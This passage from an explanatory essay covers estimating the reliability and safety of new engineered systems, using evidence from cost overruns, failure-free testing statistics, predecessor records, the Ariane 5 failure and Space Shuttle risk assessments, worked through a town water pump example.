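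A cost model can also include failures directly. *Reliability and Cost Modeling of Reusable Launch Vehicles* (Vera-Cruz, 2022), a master's thesis at TU Delft, models the costs and reliability of Falcon 9 together. For each failure, it includes the cost of a replacement flight, an investigation, design changes, higher insurance premiums and the time the rocket spends grounded. The launch company should expect to lose money on the early flights, before learning or reliability growth has had much effect.

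### Nuclear plants that cost more each time

Nuclear power is the best-known exception to Wright's curve. France built its reactors under favourable conditions, with centralised decisions, standardised designs and stable regulation. Yet Grubler (2010), in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up*, found that construction costs rose substantially during the programme, even after adjusting for inflation. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that later plants in the United States cost more than the first of their kind. They attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as labour supervision. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017,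 and safety rules explain only part of that increase.

Anyone who wants to learn about a reactor's safety from its cost needs to know what the money bought. Spending more on a stronger containment makes a plant safer, while paying workers who stand idle waiting for materials makes no difference to safety. A redesign may introduce new faults as well as remove old ones. Any of these can add the same amount to the total, so the higher cost of the later reactors does not show that they were more dangerous.

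### RAND's study of pioneer plants

The most thorough attempt to predict at the design stage both cost overruns and poor performance is a RAND study of chemical plants, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981). It collected data from 34 companies on 44 plants in the United States and Canada. Most of the plants used some technology that was untried on a commercial scale.

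The companies regularly underestimated their costs. Estimates made during research averaged 49% of the final cost, and those made when the engineering was nearly complete averaged 93%. These figures exclude the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in what the plant was meant to produce. These outside causes accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall, although people in the industry often blamed them.

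The plants also produced less than their designers had promised. Merrow and colleagues measured each plant's average output in the seventh to twelfth months after start-up, as a percentage of its design capacity. The plants averaged 72%, and 22 of the 43 with usable data fell short of 85%, the usual minimum goal. A plant can perform badly without endangering anyone, so these figures don't measure safety.

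Four facts about a plant predicted its output $P$ well:

$$P = 85.8 - 9.7N + 0.33B - 4.1W - 17.9S$$

Here $N$ is the number of process steps that are new to commercial use. Engineers size the equipment using equations for the flow of heat and materials through the plant, and $B$ is the percentage of these equations based on data from earlier plants instead of theory. $W$ is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble engineers had with waste during development, and $S$ is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise.

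The formula predicts that a plant that processes liquids, with one new step, 70% of its equations known from earlier plants and a waste rating of 2, will reach 91% of its design capacity. For a plant that processes solids, with three new steps, 25% of its equations known and a waste rating of 3, it predicts 35%.

A similar formula predicts the ratio of estimated to final cost. Each additional 10% of the budget spent on unproven technology lowers the ratio by about three percentage points. The ratio is also lower if the plant has many linked steps, if impurities caused trouble in development, or if the estimate leaves out items such as spare parts. A vague plan lowers it more than any of these. The ratio can be about 30 points lower for an estimate made before any engineering or site work than for one based on a finished design, and even lower if the process is still in research.

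The cost formula explains 83% of the variation among 106 estimates from 40 plants, and the performance formula explains 90% of the variation among 43 plants. These high percentages come from the same plants that the researchers used to choose and fit the formulas. The researchers had about 400 items of data on each plant, so a few were bound to fit well by luck. The companies also supplied the trouble ratings after the plants had been built, when the engineers knew how each had turned out. An engineer who remembers a disastrous start-up may also remember the development as harder than it seemed at the time. Merrow and colleagues warn against treating the coefficients as exact for other plants, though they think the formulas can help distinguish high-risk projects from low-risk ones.

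### Overruns and poor performance had different best predictors

Comparing the individual measures in the RAND data weakens the apparent case for reading an overrun as a warning, even though novelty was correlated with both overruns and low output. In the table, a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. The signs are set so that a positive number always means more trouble.

| Measure | Correlation with underestimated cost | Correlation with low output |
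|---|---|---|
| Share of cost in unproven technology | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Number of unproven steps | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Share of flow equations without data from earlier plants | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Trouble with impurities in development | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Trouble with handling solids in development | −0.06 | 0.55 |

Missing data on flows was the best single predictor of low output but was only weakly connected with cost overruns. Trouble with solids had no connection with overruns, yet plants that handled solids averaged 49% of their design capacity, compared with 84% for the others. Somebody watching only the budgets would probably have missed much of what was wrong with the plants.

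Merrow and colleagues reasonably attribute part of the difference to the fact that the price of a new step has little bearing on how well it works. In a plant where every step feeds the next, a cheap new filter can stop production as completely as an expensive new reactor. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of capacity, compared with 66% for those with at least one.

*A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), an earlier RAND survey, found that poor definition, later changes and technical novelty led to bad estimates in every type of system it examined. The link between novelty and overruns therefore extends beyond chemical plants, but there is much less evidence linking novelty to low output.

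The 1981 study predicted that the next plant of each kind would perform markedly better if it came after the first had started up, if its engineers received what the first team had learned, and if they resisted unnecessary "improvements" that add new uncertainties. Even then, the study cautioned against assuming that construction costs would fall much along a learning curve.

### Bearden's cheap spacecraft

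In the 1990s NASA tried to build spacecraft "faster, better, cheaper", flying many small missions instead of a few large ones. In May 2000, after several losses, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a US research centre for space programmes, asked in a conference paper when a mission becomes too fast and too cheap.

Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, describe his method. Bearden took more than 40 US missions launched between 1990 and 1999 and ranked each on 21 characteristics, such as mass, power and data rate. The average of a spacecraft's percentile ranks gave it a complexity score between 0 and 1. He then fitted curves for cost and development time:

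$$\text{cost} = 2.2\,e^{3.9x} \text{ million dollars}, \qquad \text{time} = 20\,e^{1.2x} \text{ months}$$

where $x$ is the complexity score and the dollars are those of 1997. With unrounded coefficients, a spacecraft of complexity 0.5 should cost about $16 million and take 38 months, and one of complexity 0.9 should cost about $76 million and take 62 months. The cost curve explained 80% of the variation and the time curve 46%. Bearden concluded that the more complex missions were more likely to fail, and that planners could use the curves as a yardstick for new ones. A proposal far below both would be a cause for concern.

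Smart and Fryer, with Born, a colleague at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, tried to reproduce this with Goddard's data. They used 14 characteristics because several of Bearden's 21 measured nearly the same thing. Complexity still explained 66% of the variation in cost, but only 7% of the variation in development time. Only half of the failed missions had cost less, or taken less time, than average for their complexity, which is about what one would expect if money and time made no difference.

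Smart and colleagues also object that half of the missions were not NASA's, and that some were tiny satellites designed to work for a few hours or days. When they left out the non-NASA missions in their approximation of Bearden's data, the fit of the cost curve fell from 78% to 51%. The complexity score followed launch mass so closely that it may largely measure weight. The curves also do not measure risk, since they relate complexity only to cost and time, and readers have to see for themselves where the failures lie.

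The data behind their charts include some instructive pairs of missions.

| Mission | Complexity | Spacecraft cost (1997 dollars) | Development | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.55 | $21 million | 24 months | Observed the Sun for years |
| WIRE | 0.55 | $22 million | 24 months | Lost its coolant soon after launch |
| NEAR | 0.89 | $67 million | 36 months | Orbited an asteroid, a year late |
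| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | $78 million | 30 months | Lost on arrival at Mars |

TRACE and WIRE had almost the same complexity, budget and schedule, but TRACE succeeded and WIRE failed. Mars Climate Orbiter cost more than NEAR, though it had six months less development time. Pairs like these are easy to find in a list of 40 missions, so they don't refute Bearden, but they do show that the complexity score leaves out a lot. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because one team supplied figures in imperial units and another read them as metric, and a score based on mass, power and data rate doesn't account for that kind of mistake.

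Bearden later applied his index to NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers. According to The Space Review, he judged the project "very fast" but adequately funded. Both rovers landed safely in January 2004 and worked for years. This supports the method only slightly, because most missions with an adequate budget succeed anyway.

Underfunding a complex project plausibly makes it more dangerous, since tests and second checks are among the first things a manager can cut. Bearden's study is consistent with this, but its results are too fragile to establish how much money is too little.

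### Overruns and hidden risk

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that unexpected costs and unexpected dangers in space programmes may have the same causes. Such a link would be useful because a budget overrun can be seen while a project is under way, whereas the chance of losing a new vehicle has to be estimated with a model. However, they say only that the link is "not difficult to imagine" and offer no data that match overruns with losses.

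A 2012 report by NASA's Inspector General attributed the agency's cost overruns to a culture of optimism, the complexity of the technology, unstable funding, and a shortage of small projects on which managers could gain experience. Optimism, complexity, and inexperience could plausibly hide risks as well as costs. Unstable funding seems less likely to. If Congress delays a payment and a team has to wait, the project costs more even though its design has no new faults.

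Optimistic estimates can also use up a physical margin. The Aerospace Corporation (2008) found that spacecraft in ten missions gained an average of 43% in mass during development, when the usual reserve was 30%. Engineers who run out of reserve have to cut mass, for example by thinning a structure or removing a spare part. Mass growth therefore links bad estimates to weaker designs more directly than the cost figures do.

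The James Webb Space Telescope shows that a project can go far over budget and still succeed. According to the US Government Accountability Office, whose figures Benjamin and colleagues quote, its expected lifetime cost rose from $1.6 billion in 1996 to $8.8 billion in 2013, or 3.6 times as much after inflation. The telescope was launched in December 2021 and has worked very well. Part of an overrun may pay for work that prevents failure. In the RAND plants, costs rose as engineers discovered problems and added a unit to remove impurities or a corrosion-resistant metal. A project that stays within its budget may have had no such problems, or its engineers may not have looked for them.

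Even if overruns and failures are correlated, a buyer who already knows whether a project's design is novel might learn nothing more about its risk of failure from an overrun. Suppose 50 of 100 projects have novel designs, and 80% of these overrun and 40% fail. The other 50 have familiar designs, and 20% of these overrun and 10% fail. Suppose also that overruns and failures are unrelated within each group.

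| | Over budget | Within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Novel designs | 40, of which 16 fail | 10, of which 4 fail |
| Familiar designs | 10, of which 1 fails | 40, of which 4 fail |
| All designs | 50, of which 17 fail | 50, of which 8 fail |

Projects that overrun fail about twice as often as the rest, 34% against 16%. But a buyer who knows a design is novel should expect a 40% chance of failure whether or not the project overran. Novelty is usually easier to see than an overrun, and can be seen earlier. The overrun helps predict failure only if it reveals novelty the buyer had missed, for instance when a supposedly standard pump turns out to need a completely new controller.

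Budgets also depend on what somebody was willing to approve. In *Space Exploration on a Budget Balances Risk and Innovation*, an article on Space.com, Bearden complains of "unreasonable pressure being applied to all missions sets" and says NASA should choose its priorities and fund them properly. If every project gets too little, a small budget is no longer a sign of unusual risk. At some of the companies in the RAND study, managers sent estimates back because they were too high, and the estimators cut the reserves and made more optimistic assumptions. The new estimates were even further below the final cost, and Merrow and colleagues dropped these cases from their analysis.

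Suppose two manufacturers each spend 2 million euros developing the same pump. One had estimated 1.9 million, and the other's managers had insisted on an estimate of 1.2 million. The first project overruns by 5% and the second by 67%, but if both teams did the same work, the pumps are equally likely to fail.

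## What failure-free testing shows, and what a successor inherits

The town can learn little from spending records about how the new pump will run, so it might ask the manufacturer for a trial. The pump's electronic controller has to restart the motor after every power cut. Suppose the manufacturer cuts the power 300 times and the motor restarts every time.

### Three divided by p

Let $p$ be the probability that the controller fails on any one restart. If $p$ stays the same and the restarts do not affect one another, the controller gets through $n$ restarts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A poor controller can therefore pass by luck. To keep the chance of that at 5% or less, the tester needs

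$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. The 300 restarts thus support the claim that $p$ is below 1%, with 95% confidence. A claim of less than one failure in 1,000 takes 3,000 restarts. For a system that runs continuously, the same rule asks for $3/\lambda$ failure-free hours to show a failure rate below $\lambda$.

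Here, 95% confidence means that a controller with a failure probability of 1% or more would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such trials. The tester cannot conclude from the trial alone that this controller has a 95% chance of having a failure probability below 1%, because that chance also depends on how reliable such controllers usually are.

Failures make the trial longer. The same claim takes about 4.7/$p$ restarts in total if the controller fails once, and about 6.3/$p$ if it fails twice. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have a different controller, and strictly they have to restart the count from zero, unless they use a reliability growth model to carry over some of the evidence.

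The test restarts also have to resemble restarts in actual use. Three hundred power cuts on one warm afternoon may provide much less evidence than 300 spread over a year. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how an assessor can account for doubt about whether the tests are independent and still calculate a limit on the failure probability.

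### 275 million miles

The same rule applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examined whether developers could show that their cars were safe by driving them. According to the RAND report, 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by this rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need more than twelve years to drive that far. Paddock told Automotive Fleet at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, though fleets have driven far more since.

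Injury rates are much easier to test. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule requires only about 4 million miles without an injury.

A car that causes half as many deaths as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing the 275-million-mile trial without a death. A trial that allows for some deaths has to be longer. A car that causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the cars would need to drive millions of miles, if not billions, and that developers would have to find other ways of testing them.

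### One failure in a billion hours

Some software has to be far more reliable than a driver. If an aircraft's flight-control software may fail no more than once in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Even a fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to accumulate them.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Software that only just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one. Some software may well be that reliable, but nobody could establish that by running it.

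Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One was to fix faults and extrapolate the improvement. They took six programs from an earlier experiment and fitted a curve to each program's falling failure rate. In one program, each fix removed about three quarters of the remaining failure rate. If that continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) For the program that improved fastest, the last fault would take 45,000 years to appear.

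The other way was to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agreed on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, each run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that a particular set of versions hardly ever fails together, engineers would have to run the same impossibly long test.

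Testing is more useful for systems that are rarely used. Butler and Finelli calculate that software that receives one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real systems could be tested so quickly, since somebody also has to check each answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's view, since they object only to claims of extreme reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* finds both views in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical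 software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### An even chance of running as long again

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They asked what someone should believe about a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing.

The answer depends on the prior, meaning what the person believed before the test. Suppose she starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After the test, the chance that the program survives another $t$ hours is

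$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

where $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$ is the weight she now gives to each failure rate $\lambda$. If $t$ equals $t_0$, the chance is one half. A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an 11% chance of lasting a year of 8,000 hours.

This flat prior is pessimistic because most of the failure rates it makes equally likely are very high. Another common choice, which weights each rate by $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, raises the chance from one half to 71%. Neither figure is close to the near-certainty an aircraft needs.

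The assessor may also start with other evidence that is worth $b$ hours of failure-free running. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

$$\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}$$

If an assessor tests a program for 10,000 hours without failure and wants an even chance that it will run for a billion more without failing, her earlier evidence has to be equivalent to 999,990,000 hours of failure-free operation. Nearly all her confidence would then come from what she believed before the test. For a new design, the most tempting source of such evidence is its predecessor's record.

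### "At least as good as the old one"

The argument from a predecessor usually runs as follows:

1. The old controller has a long record and rarely fails.
2. The new controller is at least as good as the old one.
3. Therefore the new controller rarely fails.

Regulators accept versions of this argument. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get simplified approval by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe overall as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) cite both examples and work out how much the argument can establish in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

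Suppose the town wants to know whether the new controller fails on fewer than one restart in 1,000. The assessor has some doubt $\alpha$ that even the old controller was that good, and is confident to degree $c$ that the new one is at least as good as the old. The claim about the new controller can be false only if one of these beliefs is false. In the worst case the two doubts do not overlap, so they add up, and the confidence that the argument guarantees is

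$$1 - \alpha - (1-c) = c - \alpha$$

Suppose $c$ is 95% and the old controller's record grows. Each doubt in the table is the probability that a controller that fails once in 1,000 restarts would have produced such a record. An assessor with a flat prior would have roughly the same doubt.

| Old controller's restarts, none failed | Doubt about the old controller | Guaranteed confidence in the new one |
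|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 58% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 90% |
| 4,600 | 1% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | just under 95% |
| 1,000,000 | practically none | 95% |

A longer record for the old controller cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above 95%, because the old controller's restarts provide no evidence about whether the new one is worse. Only evidence about the new controller, or about the changes between the two, can reduce the remaining 5%.

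The limit applies to the claim that the new controller is as good as the old one is known to be, but the assessor can be more confident in a weaker claim. Suppose she thinks that if the new controller is worse, there is a 90% chance that it is less than ten times as bad. She can then be 99.5% sure that it fails on fewer than one restart in 100, which may be enough for a town pump.

It is hard to say where the 95% would come from. Littlewood and colleagues know of no one who has put a number on this belief, and they chose the numbers in their own examples arbitrarily. They think programmers who try to fix a bug usually succeed, which suggests a figure above 50%. Some of the Centaur upper stage's failures came from changes meant to improve it, so 95% may be too high for a substantial redesign.

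### Testing the replacement

Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits them. A full Bayesian calculation would require her to say how likely she thinks each possible pair of failure probabilities for the two systems is.

In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure probability could be as high as 11%, because these beliefs don't rule out that it always fails. Ten successful trials reduce this worst case to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. The first few tests are very valuable because they quickly rule out disastrous mistakes.

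After that, further tests barely help. The worst case never falls below one in 1,000, even after a million successes, because the assessor has not allowed for the possibility that the old system is better than that or that the new one improves on it. To get past this limit, she needs more detailed beliefs about the old system. If she also gives it a 50% chance of having no faults, 10,000 successful trials bring the worst case down to about one in 27,000. Somebody then has to justify the 50%, and Littlewood and colleagues call the best way to do that an open question.

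They also warn that updating beliefs about the old system with tests of the new one gives too optimistic a result, though it might seem cautious to an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse. A new system that is no worse than a bad old one can still be fairly bad, and a fairly bad system can pass many tests that a very bad one would fail. In one of their examples, with 100,000 successful trials, this method gives an expected failure probability of about one in 112,000, while the worst case is one in 38,000.

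*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to Littlewood and Strigini's question of how likely a system is to run for a further period without failure. It finds the lowest probability across all the priors an assessor is willing to consider, so she does not have to choose between a flat prior and another one, though she still has to decide which priors to include.

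### The first flight of Ariane 5

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a case study in systems engineering, puts the loss at about 1.9 billion francs ($370 million) and the delay to the programme at a year.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movements in space. Engineers had carried the system over from Ariane 4 with practically the same software. On Ariane 4, the part of the software that aligned the system on the launch pad kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could resume quickly. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently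 and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed below this limit with an adequate margin. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit. The conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required.

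The backup unit ran identical software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in a conversion and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this. If the value that overflowed rises in proportion to velocity, a safety factor of 4 on Ariane 4 becomes 0.8 on Ariane 5.

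Ground tests could have exposed the fault. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions such as vibration, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real unit. The team had planned to include the real unit but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered the unit already qualified. The Board thought the team's technical reasons were valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

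Littlewood and colleagues treat Ariane 5 as the reverse of their own problem. In their model, a new system takes over in the same conditions, whereas Ariane 5 reused an old system in new conditions, on the doubtful belief that these were no more demanding. They think their mathematics applies directly, with $c$ as the confidence in that belief. The accident also makes their worst case look less far-fetched. Software that had worked on Ariane 4 would probably have failed on every normal flight of Ariane 5, and one realistic simulation would have revealed the problem.

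### Conditions for inheriting a record

An earlier system's record is the safest guide to its successor when the function and conditions of use stay the same and the engineers understand everything that has changed. Ariane 5 did not fully meet any of these criteria, even though the code of its alignment software had hardly changed. The software no longer had a function after lift-off, the trajectory was different, and nobody had worked out how the new trajectory would affect the software.

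Engineers can check much of this at the design stage. The Board recommended that they identify every assumption in the software about the values it receives, and compare those assumptions with the limits on the equipment's use. It also recommended that suppliers state those limits and that specifications and tests include trajectory data. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to run real trajectories through the unit's electronics and to give equipment makers better information about how the rocket would use their products.

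Engineers can apply these conditions part by part, which is often the only way a new design can inherit anything, but the doubts accumulate. If a pump reuses ten parts, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing worse in its new setting, the chance that all ten do at least as well as before is about 60%.

Suppose the manufacturer drops the new controller and reuses the old one, which has restarted pumps for twelve years without a failure. The old motor takes five seconds to reach full speed. If a motor hasn't reached full speed after eight seconds, the controller registers a jam and cuts the power. The larger pump has a heavier impeller and takes nine seconds. The controller will pass all 300 restarts if the manufacturer tests it with the old motor on the bench, but it will fail the first restart with the larger pump connected.

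## Risk estimates made before operation, and what happened

An engineer calculating the larger pump's risk could have allowed for the controller's eight-second cut-off only if they had thought of it. Any probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has the same limitation.

### How engineers build a PRA

Suppose the waterworks wants to know how likely the town is to lose its water for a day, if one of the larger pumps runs and another stands by. The engineers work in five steps:

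1. They define the loss, here a day without water.
2. They list the events that could start a chain of failures leading to it, such as a power cut.
3. They follow each event forward through the safeguards that would have to fail before the loss occurs. The branching diagram they draw is called an event tree.
4. They work backwards from the failure of each safeguard to the parts that could cause it, which gives a fault tree. They take the probabilities from service records, tests or expert judgement.
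5. They multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add up the sequences.

If event $i$ happens $f_i$ times a year and safeguard $j$ then fails with probability $p_{ij}$, the chance of a loss in a year is approximately

$$P \approx \sum_i f_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

Suppose the standby pump fails to start once in 50 attempts.

| What stops the main pump | How often | Chance per year that the standby fails too |
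|---|---|---|
| The seal wears through | Once in 8 years | 1 in 400 |
| The power fails (10 times a year) and the controller does not restart the motor (1 time in 400) | Once in 40 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| The motor burns out | Once in 60 years | 1 in 3,000 |
| **Total** | | **1 in 300** |

The table is useful even if the total is wrong. The seal accounts for three quarters of the listed risk, so the town gains more from a better seal than from a better motor. NASA (2016) recommends doing a PRA at the start of design, when safety measures cost least to add.

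But the total leaves out any sequence that nobody listed. If both pumps have the old controller with its eight-second cut-off, neither will run, and the table doesn't account for that shared fault.

According to Benjamin and colleagues, probabilistic risk assessments are good at finding combinations of part failures that spread along the connections designers intended. They are worse at finding effects that spread in other ways, such as the foam striking Columbia's wing or the gas leaking from Challenger's booster. Tests of separate parts tend to miss such interactions, and testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions often enough to find rare ones usually costs too much.

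### The Space Shuttle's estimates

When the Shuttle first flew in April 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. A news report reposted on collectSPACE, a website for space enthusiasts, says that managers then put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

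Benjamin and colleagues list the more formal estimates that followed. All of them give the chance of losing the crew on one flight.

| Date | Estimate | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement, by the consultants J. H. Wiggins |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | A similar approach with more use of failure data, by R. K. Weatherwax |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited to some systems and phases of flight |
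| 1998 | 1 in 234 | A similar PRA that did not integrate the parts of the vehicle |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRAs, made after the loss of Columbia |
| 2011 | 1 in 12, for the first flight only | A PRA applied in hindsight |
| 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 | A count of the Shuttles lost |

Only the figure in the last row is a count. The others are judgements or model outputs, including the 1 in 12, which nobody could have measured from a single flight.

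Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with a constant risk anywhere from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560 per flight. This record is strong evidence against the 1982 estimate of 1 in 1,000, because at that risk the chance of two or more losses would have been under 1%. At the 1998 figure of 1 in 234, the chance would have been 11%, which is low but not enough to rule that figure out.

The full PRAs agree well with the count, but the analysts already knew about both accidents and were calculating the risk of the improved Shuttle that flew in the last years of the programme, so the PRAs were not successful forecasts. The 1998 figure may be so low partly because it left out some accident sequences, each of which would have added to the total risk.

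The retrospective figure comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011). Hamlin, a NASA risk analyst, used the latest Shuttle PRA, which drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. The collectSPACE report describes a similar NASA analysis and gives slightly higher risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

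In Hamlin's results, the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the orbiter. NASA had made that change to comply with a workplace safety directive. The changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the Shuttle's risk, but Hamlin emphasises the sudden changes. If she is right, successful flights did little to make the Shuttle safer until an accident showed NASA what to fix.

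The early flight record does not contradict Hamlin's retrospective estimate. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one, and the chance of losing no more than one was about 27%. But even at a risk of 1 in 50, the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in those flights would have been 40%, so the case for 1 in 12 depends almost entirely on the engineering in the model.

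### Separating known from hidden risk

Benjamin and colleagues used Hamlin's results to estimate how much of the Shuttle's risk was hidden, meaning unknown or underappreciated. For the first flight, they replaced the high retrospective probabilities of two accident sequences (debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic failure of a solid booster) with recent, much lower ones. The lower values represented what an assessor would have calculated if neither accident had happened. This change reduced the flight's total estimated risk from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42.

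They applied the same process to later flights and estimated that the total risk was about five times the known risk just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about three times before the 87th. They attribute the loss of Challenger, like that of Columbia, to an underappreciated risk. They think that fairly mature technology and extensive tests had removed most of the unknown risks before the first flight.

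These ratios compare one calculation with another. The known risk is a reconstruction by someone who knew which two entries to change. An assessor in 1981 might have given the boosters a higher risk, which would make the ratios smaller. Both totals also leave out any danger that never destroyed a Shuttle and remains unnoticed, and including it would make the ratios larger.

Most of the older rockets never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred both the total and the known risk from the record of failures. The ratio of total to known risk at the start was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya family, 3 for Atlas and 1 for Delta.

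### A margin for hidden risk

Benjamin and colleagues used these ratios to make a table of how much to add to a calculated risk before a system first operates. The margin is the ratio minus one, so if the total risk is five times the known risk, the margin is four times the known risk.

| Added margin, as a multiple of known risk | Design | Time pressure | Priorities and management | Main basis |
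|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | – | – | Four rocket programmes after 125 flights |
| About 1 | No significantly new technology, scaling or tight coupling | Mild at most | Safety first, inclusive management | Delta |
| About 2 | New technology, new integration, scaling or tight coupling | Moderate | Cost and schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical | Atlas |
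| About 2 | As above | Significant | Safety first, inclusive management | The Shuttle, if it had flown with the improvements made after Columbia |
| About 4 | As above | Significant | Cost or schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical | The Shuttle as it was |
| Up to 9 | New technology, or scaling well beyond what the designers know | Extreme | Cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical | Soyuz and Molniya |

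If the margin is $m$ times the known risk, then

$$P_{\text{total}} = (1+m)\,P_{\text{known}}$$

Suppose the waterworks' new pumps belong in the row with a margin of 4. The calculated risk of 1 in 300 becomes 5 in 300, or 1 in 60. If the town will accept a risk of no more than 1 in 100 in the first year, the calculated risk must be 1 in 500 or lower. The town could also set a stricter goal for later years, after its engineers have had time to find and remove some of the hidden risks.

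The choice of row can decide whether a design passes. The two rows with significant time pressure differ only in priorities and management. The pumps' total risk is 1 in 100 with a margin of 2, which just meets the town's limit, but exceeds it with a margin of 4. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the manufacturer really puts safety before its delivery date, which is hard to learn from its managers because few would admit to putting the date first.

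### Reactor meltdowns

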